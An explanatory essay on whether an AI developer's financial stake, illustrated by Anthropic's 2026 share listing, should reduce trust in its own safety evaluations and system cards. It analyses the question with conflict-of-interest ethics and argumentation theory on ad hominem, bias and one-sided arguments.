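# Should a developer's financial interests discount its own safety evaluations?

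## What is a developer judging when it tests its own model, and what does it stand to gain?

A developer's safety evaluation is a test or judgement of an AI model's dangers by the company that builds and sells it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of large models test them for dangerous abilities before selling access. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also gives the company's opinion on whether the model is safe enough to release. Governments, customers and researchers rely on these reports, often because they have had no comparable access to the model. A favourable verdict lets the company start earning money from the model. Critics base two objections on this fact, one that the company's commitments conflict and the other that it has not weighed both sides of the evidence. Assessing either objection requires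 knowing what the company is judging and how much money depends on the verdict.

### From a list of dangers to a published verdict

A developer starts by choosing which dangers to test for. The list usually includes help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the model's capacity to act in ways its makers did not intend. The developer does not test for dangers it leaves off the list, so this choice shapes the final report before anyone has run the model.

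Next, the developer builds the tests. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so testers use stand-ins such as exam questions about laboratory procedures, break-ins on a simulated computer network, or trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with and without the model. Specialists disagree about how well these stand-ins match the real danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

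The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. A model may score badly because the testers phrased the task clumsily, allowed one attempt instead of ten, withheld tools such as a web browser, or used a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker with months to experiment might get much more out of it. So a low score is good evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard, which takes staff and time. In the papers it filed for its share offering in October 2026, Anthropic conceded that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

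The developer compares the results with a threshold it set itself, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Suppose the threshold is success on half of 50 hacking tasks, and the model completes 22, or 44%. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. Based on this result, the developer could write either that the model fell short of the threshold or that it cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

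The company then judges how much risk remains once its safeguards are working, such as filters that block harmful requests, monitoring of accounts and limits on who may use the model. This is harder than the earlier measurement because it depends on what determined people will do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that users might get around its safeguards, that the safeguards might go out of date and that someone might disable them by mistake.

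Managers then decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit it to a few vetted customers, delay it, or withhold it. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

Last, the company publishes the system card. The card puts measurements, such as 22 tasks out of 50, next to opinions, such as the view that the remaining risk is low, and a hurried reader may give both the same weight. Bommasani and colleagues value tests before release as early indicators of how a model may affect society, but they worry that people will mistake these tests for safety assurances. They also cite a 2024 index in which 14 large developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them. Those scores are two years old, and practice may have changed.

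### Who runs the test

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor tests it for the developer. Bommasani and colleagues define a third-party evaluator as one with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. They see two advantages in third parties besides independence. Thousands of people are willing to examine a model, far more than any company has on its own team, and they come from a wider range of countries, institutions and disciplines, which helps them notice what the team has missed.

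"Outside evaluator" is a looser term that covers anyone other than the developer, whoever pays them. It doesn't settle how independent a tester is, since a system card may describe both a paid contractor and a university laboratory working on its own grant as outside testers. Even an unpaid researcher needs access to the model and permission to probe it, and Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research.

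### When an interest becomes a conflict

Professional ethics has two standard accounts of what a conflict of interest is. In *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, the philosopher Michael Davis says that a person who is supposed to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf has a conflict of interest if some special connection, commitment or other interest makes him less likely to judge correctly than he otherwise would. In the commentary's example, a society of engineers offers to cover travel, meals and a few nights' lodging for members of the state board that licenses engineers, worth perhaps $500 per member. Davis thinks that even this raises more than a problem of appearances, because board members may later view the society "with a friendlier eye than the facts justify".

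In *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a review of a book that Davis co-edited, Dudzinski quotes Davis's more general formula: an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgment". Such a tendency need not affect every judgment, or always push in the same direction. In *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis discusses a professor on a research funding committee that is considering his own proposal. The professor may mark his rivals down without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that he marks them too generously, and he cannot know which he is doing. Davis's concern is that the professor's judgment becomes less reliable.

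The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the other account in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993). He separates a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. He defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about the primary one. For an AI developer, the primary interest is judging the model's dangers correctly, and the secondary interests include revenue and the share price. Thompson's wording suggests that judgement leans towards the money, whereas Davis leaves the direction open. Readers who know which way a verdict leans can correct for it, but if they know only that it is unreliable, they can only trust it less.

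On both accounts, a conflict of interest is a situation, so pointing one out is not an accusation of wrongdoing. A National Academies committee, drawing on Thompson's work, stated in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. Most secondary interests are legitimate. Ambition and loyalty to friends can distort judgement as well as money can, but rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure. The committee explained that such rules do not simply examine people's motives because outsiders can rarely establish what motivated a decision, and those competent to judge the decision itself may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. The encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest* points out that every way of paying a doctor creates some conflict, since fees for each service reward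 too much treatment and fixed budgets reward too little.

The fit with AI companies is imperfect. A licensed engineer judges on behalf of a client, while no member of the public hired Anthropic or OpenAI to judge anything. But people outside the company rely on its verdict and few of them can check it, which is what makes conflicts of interest worrying in medicine and engineering. The remedies fit less well. Davis lists three for a real conflict: give up the interest, withdraw from the decision, or get informed consent from the person one is judging for. A company that depends on selling models cannot give up its interest in selling them, but it could let someone else make the judgment. It can also disclose its interest in a system card, but nobody has asked the public to consent to it.

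The objection that a developer's commitments conflict uses "commitment" in the sense used by argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with one another. They mean a position that a speaker has taken and must defend or retract. Universities and other employers use the similar term "conflict of commitment" for a different problem, in which a staff member's outside activities compete with the job, such as teaching at another institution or working on a political campaign. As the National Academies committee explained, that worry is usually about time and effort and has little to do with the risk of slanted judgement.

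### What a favourable verdict is worth

Anthropic's stakes are the easiest to see because it had to publish a registration statement, the S-1, before listing its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, including share options and similar instruments. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had raised $75 billion in June, and its total rose to $85.7 billion after its underwriters took up their options.

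Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. About half of that, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter, according to the amended filing cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

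Anthropic's future spending bears more directly on a release decision. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* repeats an earlier *Wall Street Journal* count of $475 billion over a decade for computing capacity alone, most of it in agreements that Anthropic cannot cancel. Customers, by contrast, pay largely for what they use. NDTV Profit reports the company's warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

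When a release is delayed, the company keeps selling its old models and loses only the extra business the new one would have brought, but its computing bills are still due on the same dates. Its revenue rose by roughly $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A delay that removed a tenth of such a rise would cost over half a billion dollars, though this is an illustration and no company has given it as an estimate. Customers can also move to a rival during a delay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this happened to some extent in the third quarter, when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

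Losing one large customer would hurt too. Two of them bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic says they are "widely believed" to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Still, the company is in no danger of running out of money soon. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and could afford to wait some months for a test result. Waiting would put its growth and its place among its rivals at risk.

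Staff have a personal stake as well. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, citing the filing, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei owns or controls 245 million shares and that each of the six other co-founders owns more than 200 million. At the offer price, Amodei's shares are worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cut their value by about $2 billion. Ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to a year. The people who run the safety tests are employees, and any who hold shares will probably still own most of them when the next few system cards come out.

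### What a wrong verdict would cost

A developer also has interests that favour caution. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic told investors that dangerous abilities may come to light only after release, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A safety failure could also damage its brand and results. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks include Amodei's reputation. A company that markets itself as careful has more to lose from a careless release than a competitor that never made that claim.

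Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection against impatient shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. The co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside investors cannot vote out managers who delay a model. But investors can sell their shares, which could lower the value of the managers' own large holdings.

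Amodei has also expressed fear of an accident, often enough that it seems sincere. On the day of the listing, he promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it. But when doctors and researchers gave similar assurances, the National Academies committee answered that such assurances miss the point, because a conflict of interest lies in a person's circumstances and exists even if the person is sincere.

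The risk of being sued does not fully offset the financial incentive to release a model. Revenue from a release starts within days, while a lawsuit may take years and the plaintiffs have to show that the model caused the harm. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, and Anthropic itself warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would fall mostly on people who own none of its shares. Fear of liability therefore probably does more to prevent medium-sized accidents that lawyers can trace to a product, such as a break-in at a customer's business, than to prevent the rare and very large harms that much of the testing exists to find.

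## How does the charge of conflicting commitments differ from the charge of one-sidedness?

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that little risk remains once its safeguards are working. One critic replies that the company promised to finish its tests before any release but started selling the model with the tests half done. Another replies that the company makes money if people believe its verdict. Both critics give a reason to trust the company less, but neither says anything about the model. Logicians call this kind of reply an *argumentum ad hominem*, an argument against the person. Logic textbooks have often put both replies under one heading, and many have called both fallacies. But the critics need different evidence, and the company would have to answer them differently.

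### Saying one thing and doing another

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, sets out the charge of conflicting commitments as an argumentation scheme, a template for a common pattern of everyday reasoning. He calls this one the circumstantial ad hominem argument. In slightly plainer words than his, it has three premises and a conclusion:

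- Argument premise: a speaker argues for some conclusion.
- Inconsistent commitment premise: her own actions or circumstances show that she is committed to the opposite.
- Credibility questioning premise: this clash makes it doubtful that she sincerely believes her own argument.
- Conclusion: the plausibility of her argument is "decreased or destroyed".

His standard example is a parent who tells her child not to smoke because it is unhealthy. The child answers that she smokes herself. Her conduct directly contradicts her advice, so the child has some reason to doubt that she believes it, and therefore to check her facts. But the child would go too far in concluding that smoking is harmless. The parent may have shown the child evidence of diseased lungs, and her own smoking doesn't weaken that evidence.

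Walton's scheme comes with four critical questions for testing any particular argument of this type:

1. Is there evidence for both commitments, and do they show that the speaker is inconsistent in practice?
2. Could further discussion resolve or explain the inconsistency, or show that it does not damage her credibility?
3. Is character an issue in the discussion, and does her argument depend on her credibility?
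4. Is the critic concluding only that her credibility is open to question, or that her conclusion is false?

The parent can explain her conduct by saying that she has tried hard to stop and that nicotine is addictive, which also gives the child another reason never to start. A company accused of dropping a test it had promised might similarly explain that it ran a harder one instead. If that is true, the critic has shown a change of plan but not insincerity.

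A company's credibility matters more for some parts of a system card than for others. If the company publishes its 50 hacking tasks and the full record of each attempt, specialists can check the score of 22 themselves, and the company's sincerity hardly matters. Its opinion that its filters will hold up against determined users cannot be checked this way. Readers mostly have to take the company's word for it, so evidence of insincerity does more damage.

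A critic can also point out an inconsistency without questioning anyone's sincerity. Walton gives this a separate scheme, the argument from inconsistent commitment. The speaker has claimed or indicated that she holds some position, and other evidence shows that she does not really hold it. The argument concludes only that her commitments are inconsistent. Suppose a company writes in the summary of a card that its model lacks an ability, but writes in an appendix that its tests could not rule the ability out. A critic who asks the company to correct one of the two passages is using only the argument from inconsistent commitment. If he adds that the company evidently does not believe its own summary, he makes an ad hominem argument. He needs further evidence for that claim, because careless drafting would explain the inconsistency equally well.

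### What a critic may count as a commitment

Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats a commitment as something other people infer from what a person says and does in a discussion. Argumentation theorists distinguish this from a private belief. The distinction suits companies, since it is unclear what it would mean for a company to believe something privately. Some commitments are explicit, but the other party can only guess at what Walton calls "dark-side" commitments until she asks about them directly.

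Walton's example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that proposed a greatly expanded national health-care system. Critics objected that real conservatives ought to oppose government bureaucracy where private firms can provide the service. They inferred this commitment from what conservatives generally stand for, without needing an earlier statement by the Foundation on health care. He thinks the tension was enough to require an answer. Defenders of the proposal answered that the country needed a "progressive conservatism" with room for compassion.

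*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993), a paper on personal attacks in debate, lists three places where a critic can look for commitments that a speaker has not stated in the discussion itself: what the speaker has said on other occasions, the groups he belongs to, and what he has done, including keeping silent. Critics of an AI developer can use all three, but some provide better evidence than others. A company that has published a promise to run a certain test can hardly deny the commitment. Membership in an industry association is weaker evidence, because a company may disagree with much of what the association says.

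The commitment must also actually conflict with the conduct. In another of Walton's examples, someone accuses a hunter of barbarity for killing innocent animals for his own amusement, and the hunter asks why his accuser eats harmless cattle. People who eat meat do depend on someone killing animals, but the accuser objected to killing for amusement. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan remarked that the parallel would hold only for a meat-eater who "turns butcher for amusement".

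A newspaper story from 2005 raises the same difficulty. Rocco DiSpirito, a New York chef, supported a boycott of Canadian seafood because he considered the seal hunt inhumane. Representatives of the sealers called him a hypocrite because his restaurant served foie gras, made from the livers of force-fed geese. He was inconsistent only if force-feeding geese and clubbing seals both count as inhumane, and he might have argued that they differ. Critics of AI companies face this difficulty when a company has promised only to be "responsible" or "careful", because the company can usually find a meaning of the word that fits whatever it did. The charge is much easier to support when the company has promised to complete a named test before release.

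Two sincere commitments can also conflict by accident. Walton imagines Smith, who is in an important business negotiation when he hears that his young daughter is ill at day care and needs him at once. His commitments to his job and his family do not contradict each other, but he cannot honour both that afternoon. If he has often lectured his wife on putting family first and then stays in the meeting, she can fairly ask whether he meant it.

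Anthropic is in Smith's position before the phone call. Its chief executive has promised to take as long as safety requires, and the company has signed computing contracts that it can pay for only by growing. Both commitments may be sincere, and the company can keep both until a test result calls for a long delay. Its response to that result would be evidence of which commitment comes first. Until then, it is premature to cite the contracts as proof of hypocrisy. They do show how much the company needs a favourable verdict, but that supports a charge of bias, not hypocrisy.

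### A view that fits the speaker's interests too well

Krabbe and Walton show the difference with a politician who argues, on a discussion panel in December 1990, that force may be necessary to uphold the United Nations resolutions about Kuwait. A journalist asks why he showed no such concern for international law when the UN was passing resolutions about the Palestinians. She is charging him with inconsistency, based on his silence then. She could instead have charged him with bias, by replying that he is following the party line, that his view will win him votes, or that he has just bought many shares in an arms company that would profit from a war.

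None of the charges of bias need be an attack on his character. The journalist is questioning whether he can take part seriously and sincerely in this one discussion, and she could trust him completely on other subjects. Krabbe and Walton note that an accusation about arms shares can easily turn into an attack on character. In a debate about an AI company, a critic can similarly go from saying "it profits from this verdict" to saying "its staff would say anything for money", but the second claim needs much more evidence.

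Krabbe and Walton's most important point for judging safety reports is that the charge of bias is in one respect nearly the opposite of the charge of inconsistency. A critic who alleges inconsistency says that the speaker's view does not fit the rest of his position, whereas one who alleges bias complains, "paradoxically", of the "overwhelming consistency" between the speaker's interests and his view. Critics suspect the politician with arms shares because they would expect him to want a war.

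A financial interest, by itself, supports only the charge of bias. A company that sells models and judges them safe to sell is acting consistently with what it says. Its dependence on sales is a reason to ask whether it looked hard enough for evidence of danger, but not a reason to call it a hypocrite. To establish a conflict of commitments, a critic must show that the company did something that contradicts what it said. For example, it might have promised to hold back any model that completed half of its hacking tasks, then released one that completed 30 out of 50. The same charge could be made against a charity that gives its models away, because the charge doesn't depend on money. A company that has kept every promise can still be charged with bias, because it still has a financial interest in the verdict.

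The terms can mislead readers of this literature. Older textbooks tended to use "circumstantial" for charges of both inconsistency and bias, while the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst reserved it for bias and called the charge of inconsistency *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Krabbe and Walton prefer to limit "circumstantial" to inconsistency, but they admit that this goes against established usage and offer a wide and a narrow sense as a compromise. Walton's later classification in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (2009) lists circumstantial and bias as separate subtypes, each with its own form and method of evaluation. A writer who calls the complaint about industry-funded research a "circumstantial ad hominem" therefore probably means a charge of bias.

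### From an interest to an unbalanced argument

Walton explains what is wrong with a biased argument most clearly in a passage from his 1999 book on bias, which van Laar (2005) reproduces in *One-sided arguments*. Walton writes that a biased argument "can be defined simply as a one-sided argument", meaning one that lacks the balance it would need to be two-sided. The person making it keeps arguing for one position and rejecting whatever the other side says. A balanced arguer considers all the arguments that others have made against the position and "reaches a summary judgment on which side (as a whole) has the stronger case".

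Critical balance is a standard for arguments, and a financial interest is a fact about a person or company, so critics need an extra step to connect the two. They reason that a source with an interest in one answer is less likely to have weighed the evidence on both sides. The company has an interest in a favourable verdict, so it is less likely to have done this, and its verdict deserves less trust than the same verdict from a source with nothing to gain. Stated this way, the objection is the critical-balance argument. Its weak point is the general claim about sources with an interest in one answer. The definition of bias doesn't establish how far money skews product testing, or how much trust a reader should withdraw as a result.

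The critical-balance argument can apply even when everyone is sincere. Testers may believe every word of their report and still have stopped looking for problems once the results were good enough, or checked only the alarming results for mistakes. Conversely, a hypocrite can give a balanced account of the evidence, as when a parent who smokes accurately explains the risks of smoking. A chief executive's assurance that he would never give in to commercial pressure is therefore relevant to a critic who doubts his sincerity, but it does little to answer one who doubts the balance of his company's tests. That critic needs to see how the company treated evidence against release.

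Krabbe and Walton also describe a kind of personal attack that people often confuse with charges of inconsistency and bias, though it involves neither. A retired major general tells his family that the Netherlands should send ground forces to the Gulf. His grandson answers that this is easy for him to say, since nobody is going to send him. The grandson's complaint is that the general has no standing to recommend consequences he will not suffer. He does not accuse the general of contradicting himself or having anything to gain. In 1986, Margaret Thatcher made a harsher version of this complaint about people with "inflation-proof pensions" who supported sanctions against South Africa, which she said would put black workers there out of their jobs. The political theorist Steven Lukes objected that requiring people to share the consequences of what they recommend would stop most people from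 taking a moral stand on many issues.

A critic uses the grandson's argument if he says that an AI company has no standing to judge which risks are acceptable when outsiders would bear most of the harm. A developer could make a similar argument by dismissing outside critics because they have never had full access to the model. Krabbe and Walton call this a lack-of-insight attack. In their example, a grandfather dismisses his grandson's opinion of a foreign regime because the boy has never been to the country. Krabbe and Walton reject both arguments in a serious discussion because both tend to end it. Still, each complaint has some merit. People who would bear a risk may care about it more than those who would not, and a critic who has not seen the test records may have the facts wrong. But the company could show him the records, so his not having seen them is a poor reason to dismiss him.

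### The director of the coal company

The best-known example of the charge of bias, which Krabbe and Walton take from a 1989 textbook, concerns acid rain. Wilma argues to Bob that reports have greatly exaggerated the problem and that acting on it would be prohibitively expensive. Bob replies that she is on the board of an American coal company, so her argument should not be taken at face value. Krabbe and Walton think his reply is reasonable, and a strong criticism if Wilma had not disclosed her board seat. They add that people very easily give this criticism too much weight and treat it as decisive.

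Peter Houtlosser, a Dutch argumentation theorist, noticed a difficulty with the example at a summer institute in Ontario in June 1991. If Wilma had said that acid rain is a serious problem, Bob could have replied that she was helping to cause it by working for a coal company. He can therefore accuse her of bias if she plays the problem down and of inconsistency if she takes it seriously. It seems to follow that people should never join the board of a coal company or, if they do, should stay out of discussions about acid rain. AI companies that warn about their own models face similar accusations.

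The Houtlosser dilemma depends on Bob switching charges. When Wilma plays down acid rain, her directorship counts against her because it gives her a motive to do so. When she takes acid rain seriously, she is speaking against her company's apparent interest, so Bob has to drop the charge of bias and claim that her conduct contradicts her words. If he thinks of both replies as "pointing out that she works for a coal company", he may not notice that he has changed his argument, or that he now has to show what she has done on the board.

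Krabbe and Walton resolve the dilemma by allowing Bob's criticism. They say that it shifts a burden onto Wilma, but that she must be able to meet it. If she has called acid rain serious, she might concede that the coal company contributes to it and add that she and the other directors are trying to do something about it. If she has played the problem down, she might concede that people would expect this from a coal director and add that a recent investigation by an independent agency reached the same conclusion. In either case, Bob should hear her out.

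Wilma removes the apparent contradiction between her words and her conduct by describing what the board is doing, as the smoking parent does by explaining that she is addicted. When Wilma cites the agency, she gives Bob a reason that does not rest on her own judgement, so her bias matters less, though she may still be as biased as he thinks. Bob can still ask what the directors have actually changed, who paid the agency, and whether she left out other investigations that went against her.

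An AI developer accused of bias can reply much as Wilma does with the agency, by pointing to an outside test or publishing enough for others to repeat its own. It is better placed than she is, because it controls access to the model and can usually arrange for someone else to test it. If it could do so and refuses, the charge stands. But a critic who will believe the company only after an outside body has tested the model should not dismiss every such body because the company let it in, since no developer could meet that standard.

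### Poisoning the well

A critic who argues like that is making an extreme form of the charge of bias, which logicians call poisoning the well. In Krabbe and Walton's example, the journalist says that the politician, as a member of his party, can *never* objectively assess the pros and cons. The well-poisoner treats his opponent as so dogmatic, fanatical or dishonest that nothing he says could ever be reliable, which leaves the opponent unable to reply as he could to an ordinary charge of bias. Krabbe and Walton regard poisoning the well as always fallacious in a critical discussion, their term for one in which people try to settle a disagreement by reasoned argument.

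The attack also makes the critic discard good evidence. If Wilma handed Bob the agency's raw measurements, he would have to ignore them because they came from her, although their accuracy does not depend on her honesty. Likewise, someone who refused on principle to learn anything from a developer's system card would lose the records of tests that nobody else has run, and would have to disregard even a dangerous result that the company had admitted to.

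Interests are also too common for the rule to work. An AI company's rivals gain when its model looks dangerous, campaign groups need donations, and the organisations suing Anthropic want to win their case. All of them may be right about a particular model, and some may know things that people without a stake do not. If having an interest were enough to exclude a speaker, very few informed people would be left to listen to. A critic who excludes only the company needs to explain why its interest disqualifies it when the others' interests do not disqualify them.

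Krabbe and Walton leave open that cutting someone off might be reasonable for purposes other than settling a question by argument. Conflict-of-interest rules are an example. When a research funding committee considers a member's own proposal, he steps aside and loses his vote, but his colleagues still judge the proposal on its merits. Similarly, someone other than the company that built a model could decide whether to release it and still make full use of the company's test results. People can therefore want an independent regulator without claiming that developers' reports are worthless.

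### Advocacy, inquiry and the system card

Whether one-sidedness is a fault depends on the kind of exchange. Walton, in *One-Sided Arguments*, treats bias as normal in advocacy and thinks it deserves criticism only in exchanges that people expect to be balanced. Few people would blame a defence lawyer for leaving out the prosecution's best points, because the prosecutor will make them. Most would object if the judge's summary of the evidence left them out.

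Walton's account of dialogue types offers a way to tell which exchanges ought to be balanced. In a persuasion dialogue, each participant tries to show that his own view is right. In a debate, the participants mainly want to win over a third party, such as an audience, and may use arguments that are not very rational. In an inquiry, the participants work together to prove a disputed claim from premises they know to be true, or to establish that the existing evidence is not enough to prove it. They investigate thoroughly enough that they should not have to retract their conclusions later.

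The effectiveness of a charge of inconsistency also depends on the type of dialogue. Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, considers an anti-smoking campaigner who smokes. If she is trying to persuade another smoker, his reply that she does not practise what she preaches can be extremely effective. If she is negotiating with a tobacco company, the same reply is much less effective, presumably because the two sides want a deal and do not need to believe each other about the merits of smoking.

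There is a case for calling a system card advocacy rather than inquiry. The seller writes it and publishes it with the product, usually after managers have decided on the release, so a reader should expect a defence of that decision. A company has no logical obligation to argue against itself, and its announcement of the new model, published the same day, is plainly advertising.

But a developer writes the card differently from an advertisement. It reports methods and scores, and sometimes it concludes that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, which is a normal result of an inquiry but an odd thing for an advocate to volunteer. In another of Krabbe and Walton's examples, a defence lawyer finds a clever and plausible reading of some complicated evidence, but it implies that his client is guilty. The judge dismisses the argument because the lawyer's job is to defend his client. Nobody would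 say the same of a company's safety testers who concluded that its new model was too dangerous to sell, because a safety evaluation is meant to find that out. The developer is therefore claiming to report an inquiry, and readers can fairly hold it to the standard of balance that goes with one.

Some parts of the card belong to another type of dialogue. Macagno describes mixed dialogues, such as political debates, in which participants have several purposes at once. One of the dialogue types he lists is deliberation, in which people decide on the best course of action. A company that explains why it released a model is reporting a deliberation. It can properly include the model's usefulness to customers, or even its own finances, among its reasons, as long as they don't affect its estimate of the danger. A well-written card would keep the estimate and the decision separate, so that a reader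 who accepts the company's account of the risk could still disagree with the release.

A developer could avoid the standard of balance by labelling its card "the company's case for release". That would be honest, but it would leave readers worse off. One-sided advocacy works in court because the other side also has a lawyer, with access to the evidence and time to prepare. Few outsiders have comparable access to a new AI model, and they have hardly any time to examine it before it goes on sale. If the company does not present the evidence against release, perhaps nobody else can.

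### When a one-sided argument is at fault

Even in an inquiry, nobody can deal with every objection at once. Van Laar, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, therefore refines the idea of one-sidedness. He imagines a discussion between a protagonist, who defends a claim, and an antagonist, who questions it. Whenever the protagonist gives a reason, the antagonist can challenge the reason itself or its link to the claim. An argument is one-sided at a given moment if it contains a reason or link that the antagonist can still challenge, or has challenged without getting an answer. By this definition, many arguments start out one-sided and become less so as the discussion continues, which is harmless. The protagonist commits a fault only if he in effect declares victory while such questions remain open.

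Van Laar's example is the American government's case in 2002 that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney offered supposedly irrefutable evidence, thousands of tubes said to be meant for uranium centrifuges. Nuclear scientists thought the tubes were too narrow, thick, shiny and long for centrifuges, and the tubes seemed suitable for rockets. Listeners could still have asked for proof that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, and asked why that would show that a weapons programme was under way. The government was entitled to present the tubes as evidence, but in van Laar's terms its mistake was to present them as settling the matter.

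The same analysis applies to a safety report. Suppose the company whose model completed 22 of 50 hacking tasks, against a threshold of 25, argues from this that the risk is low. A reader can challenge the reason by asking whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or whether so few tasks can show that the model is below the threshold. She can also challenge the link by asking why failure on these 28 tasks means that a skilled attacker would fail too. If the company admits that these questions are open, its argument is incomplete but legitimate, but if it writes that the tests have shown the model to be safe, it is treating them as settled too early.

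Van Laar counts a claim to have won an argument even when the arguer only implies it, and releasing a model may imply one. A company that puts a model on general sale has settled the practical question of whether to release it, however cautiously it words the model card. Still, people often have to act before an argument is over, and a company can release a model while admitting that it is unsure. The implied claim is weaker if the company starts with a few vetted customers and is ready to withdraw the model, and stronger if release is unrestricted and hard to reverse, as when anyone can download the model, because later objections can then change very little.

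A reader who has the card can apply this definition by looking for unanswered questions. She doesn't need to know anything about the company's finances, and she can rely less on guesses about its motives. Van Laar regards bias as a possible but not a necessary cause of one-sidedness. Testers who own no shares may leave the same questions open because they ran out of time, while a wealthy founder may answer all of them.

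She cannot avoid such guesses entirely. On van Laar's definition, whether an argument is one-sided depends on what the audience already accepts. If readers already accept that the hacking tasks measure danger well, they have nothing left to challenge, and the argument counts as complete for them even though a specialist would find serious gaps in it. It would also count as complete if they accept this only because the company never told them about another test with a worse result. Van Laar also acknowledges that his model does not distinguish an arguer who examines objections fairly from one who brushes them aside. A company could meet his standard by listing a dozen limitations at the back of its card, with a sentence of reassurance for each.

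A developer's financial interest is most useful to a reader at this point. Although it doesn't show that anything is missing from the card, it gives her a reason to hold off accepting inferences she might otherwise have accepted, particularly those from a test result to a favourable conclusion, and to ask the company which other tests it ran.

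## Is it fair to count a source's interest against it, and by how much?

A reader might hesitate to trust a system card because the company that wrote it will profit if she believes it. A logic teacher might call this a fallacy, because whether the model is dangerous does not depend on who owns shares in the company. On this view, she should judge the argument on its merits and ignore the company's financial interest.

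### Whether there is a fallacy

Introductory logic textbooks mostly treat personal abuse, charges of bias and charges of inconsistency as irrelevant to the merits of what someone said. David Hitchcock summarises this position in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, then argues against it. In the textbooks' view, anyone who thinks a claim is wrong has to explain what is wrong with it. In an example from Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, the Democrats claim that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living, and a critic replies by bringing up one of their past failures, which doesn't show that they are wrong about the tariff. But the Lander course makes an exception for witnesses, because a witness's character bears on whether to believe her testimony.

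Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, uses the logician Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often in real arguments and that tends to deceive. This definition excludes ways of arguing that are sometimes legitimate and mistakes that only textbook authors make. He adds that textbooks began to use *ad hominem* for personal attacks, and to condemn them, only in the late nineteenth century. For most of its history, the phrase meant arguing from the other person's own concessions, which John Locke described in 1689 as a known and ordinary practice.

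Hitchcock then looks at what people who allege bias are trying to prove. In March 2006, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to *The Globe and Mail* attacking Brigitte Bardot's character because she was campaigning against the seal hunt. A reader replied sarcastically that nobody would ever accuse the executive of defending the hunt to protect his industry's profits. Hitchcock reads this as an attempt to undermine the executive's credentials, much as the executive had tried to undermine Bardot's. The reader did not claim that the executive had his facts wrong, and gave a separate reason for opposing the hunt.

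Hitchcock's other example comes from a 2005 talk by Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist. Barker stated on a slide that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, he answered that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him by e-mail that such a remark is a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and Barker replied that he had meant exactly that.

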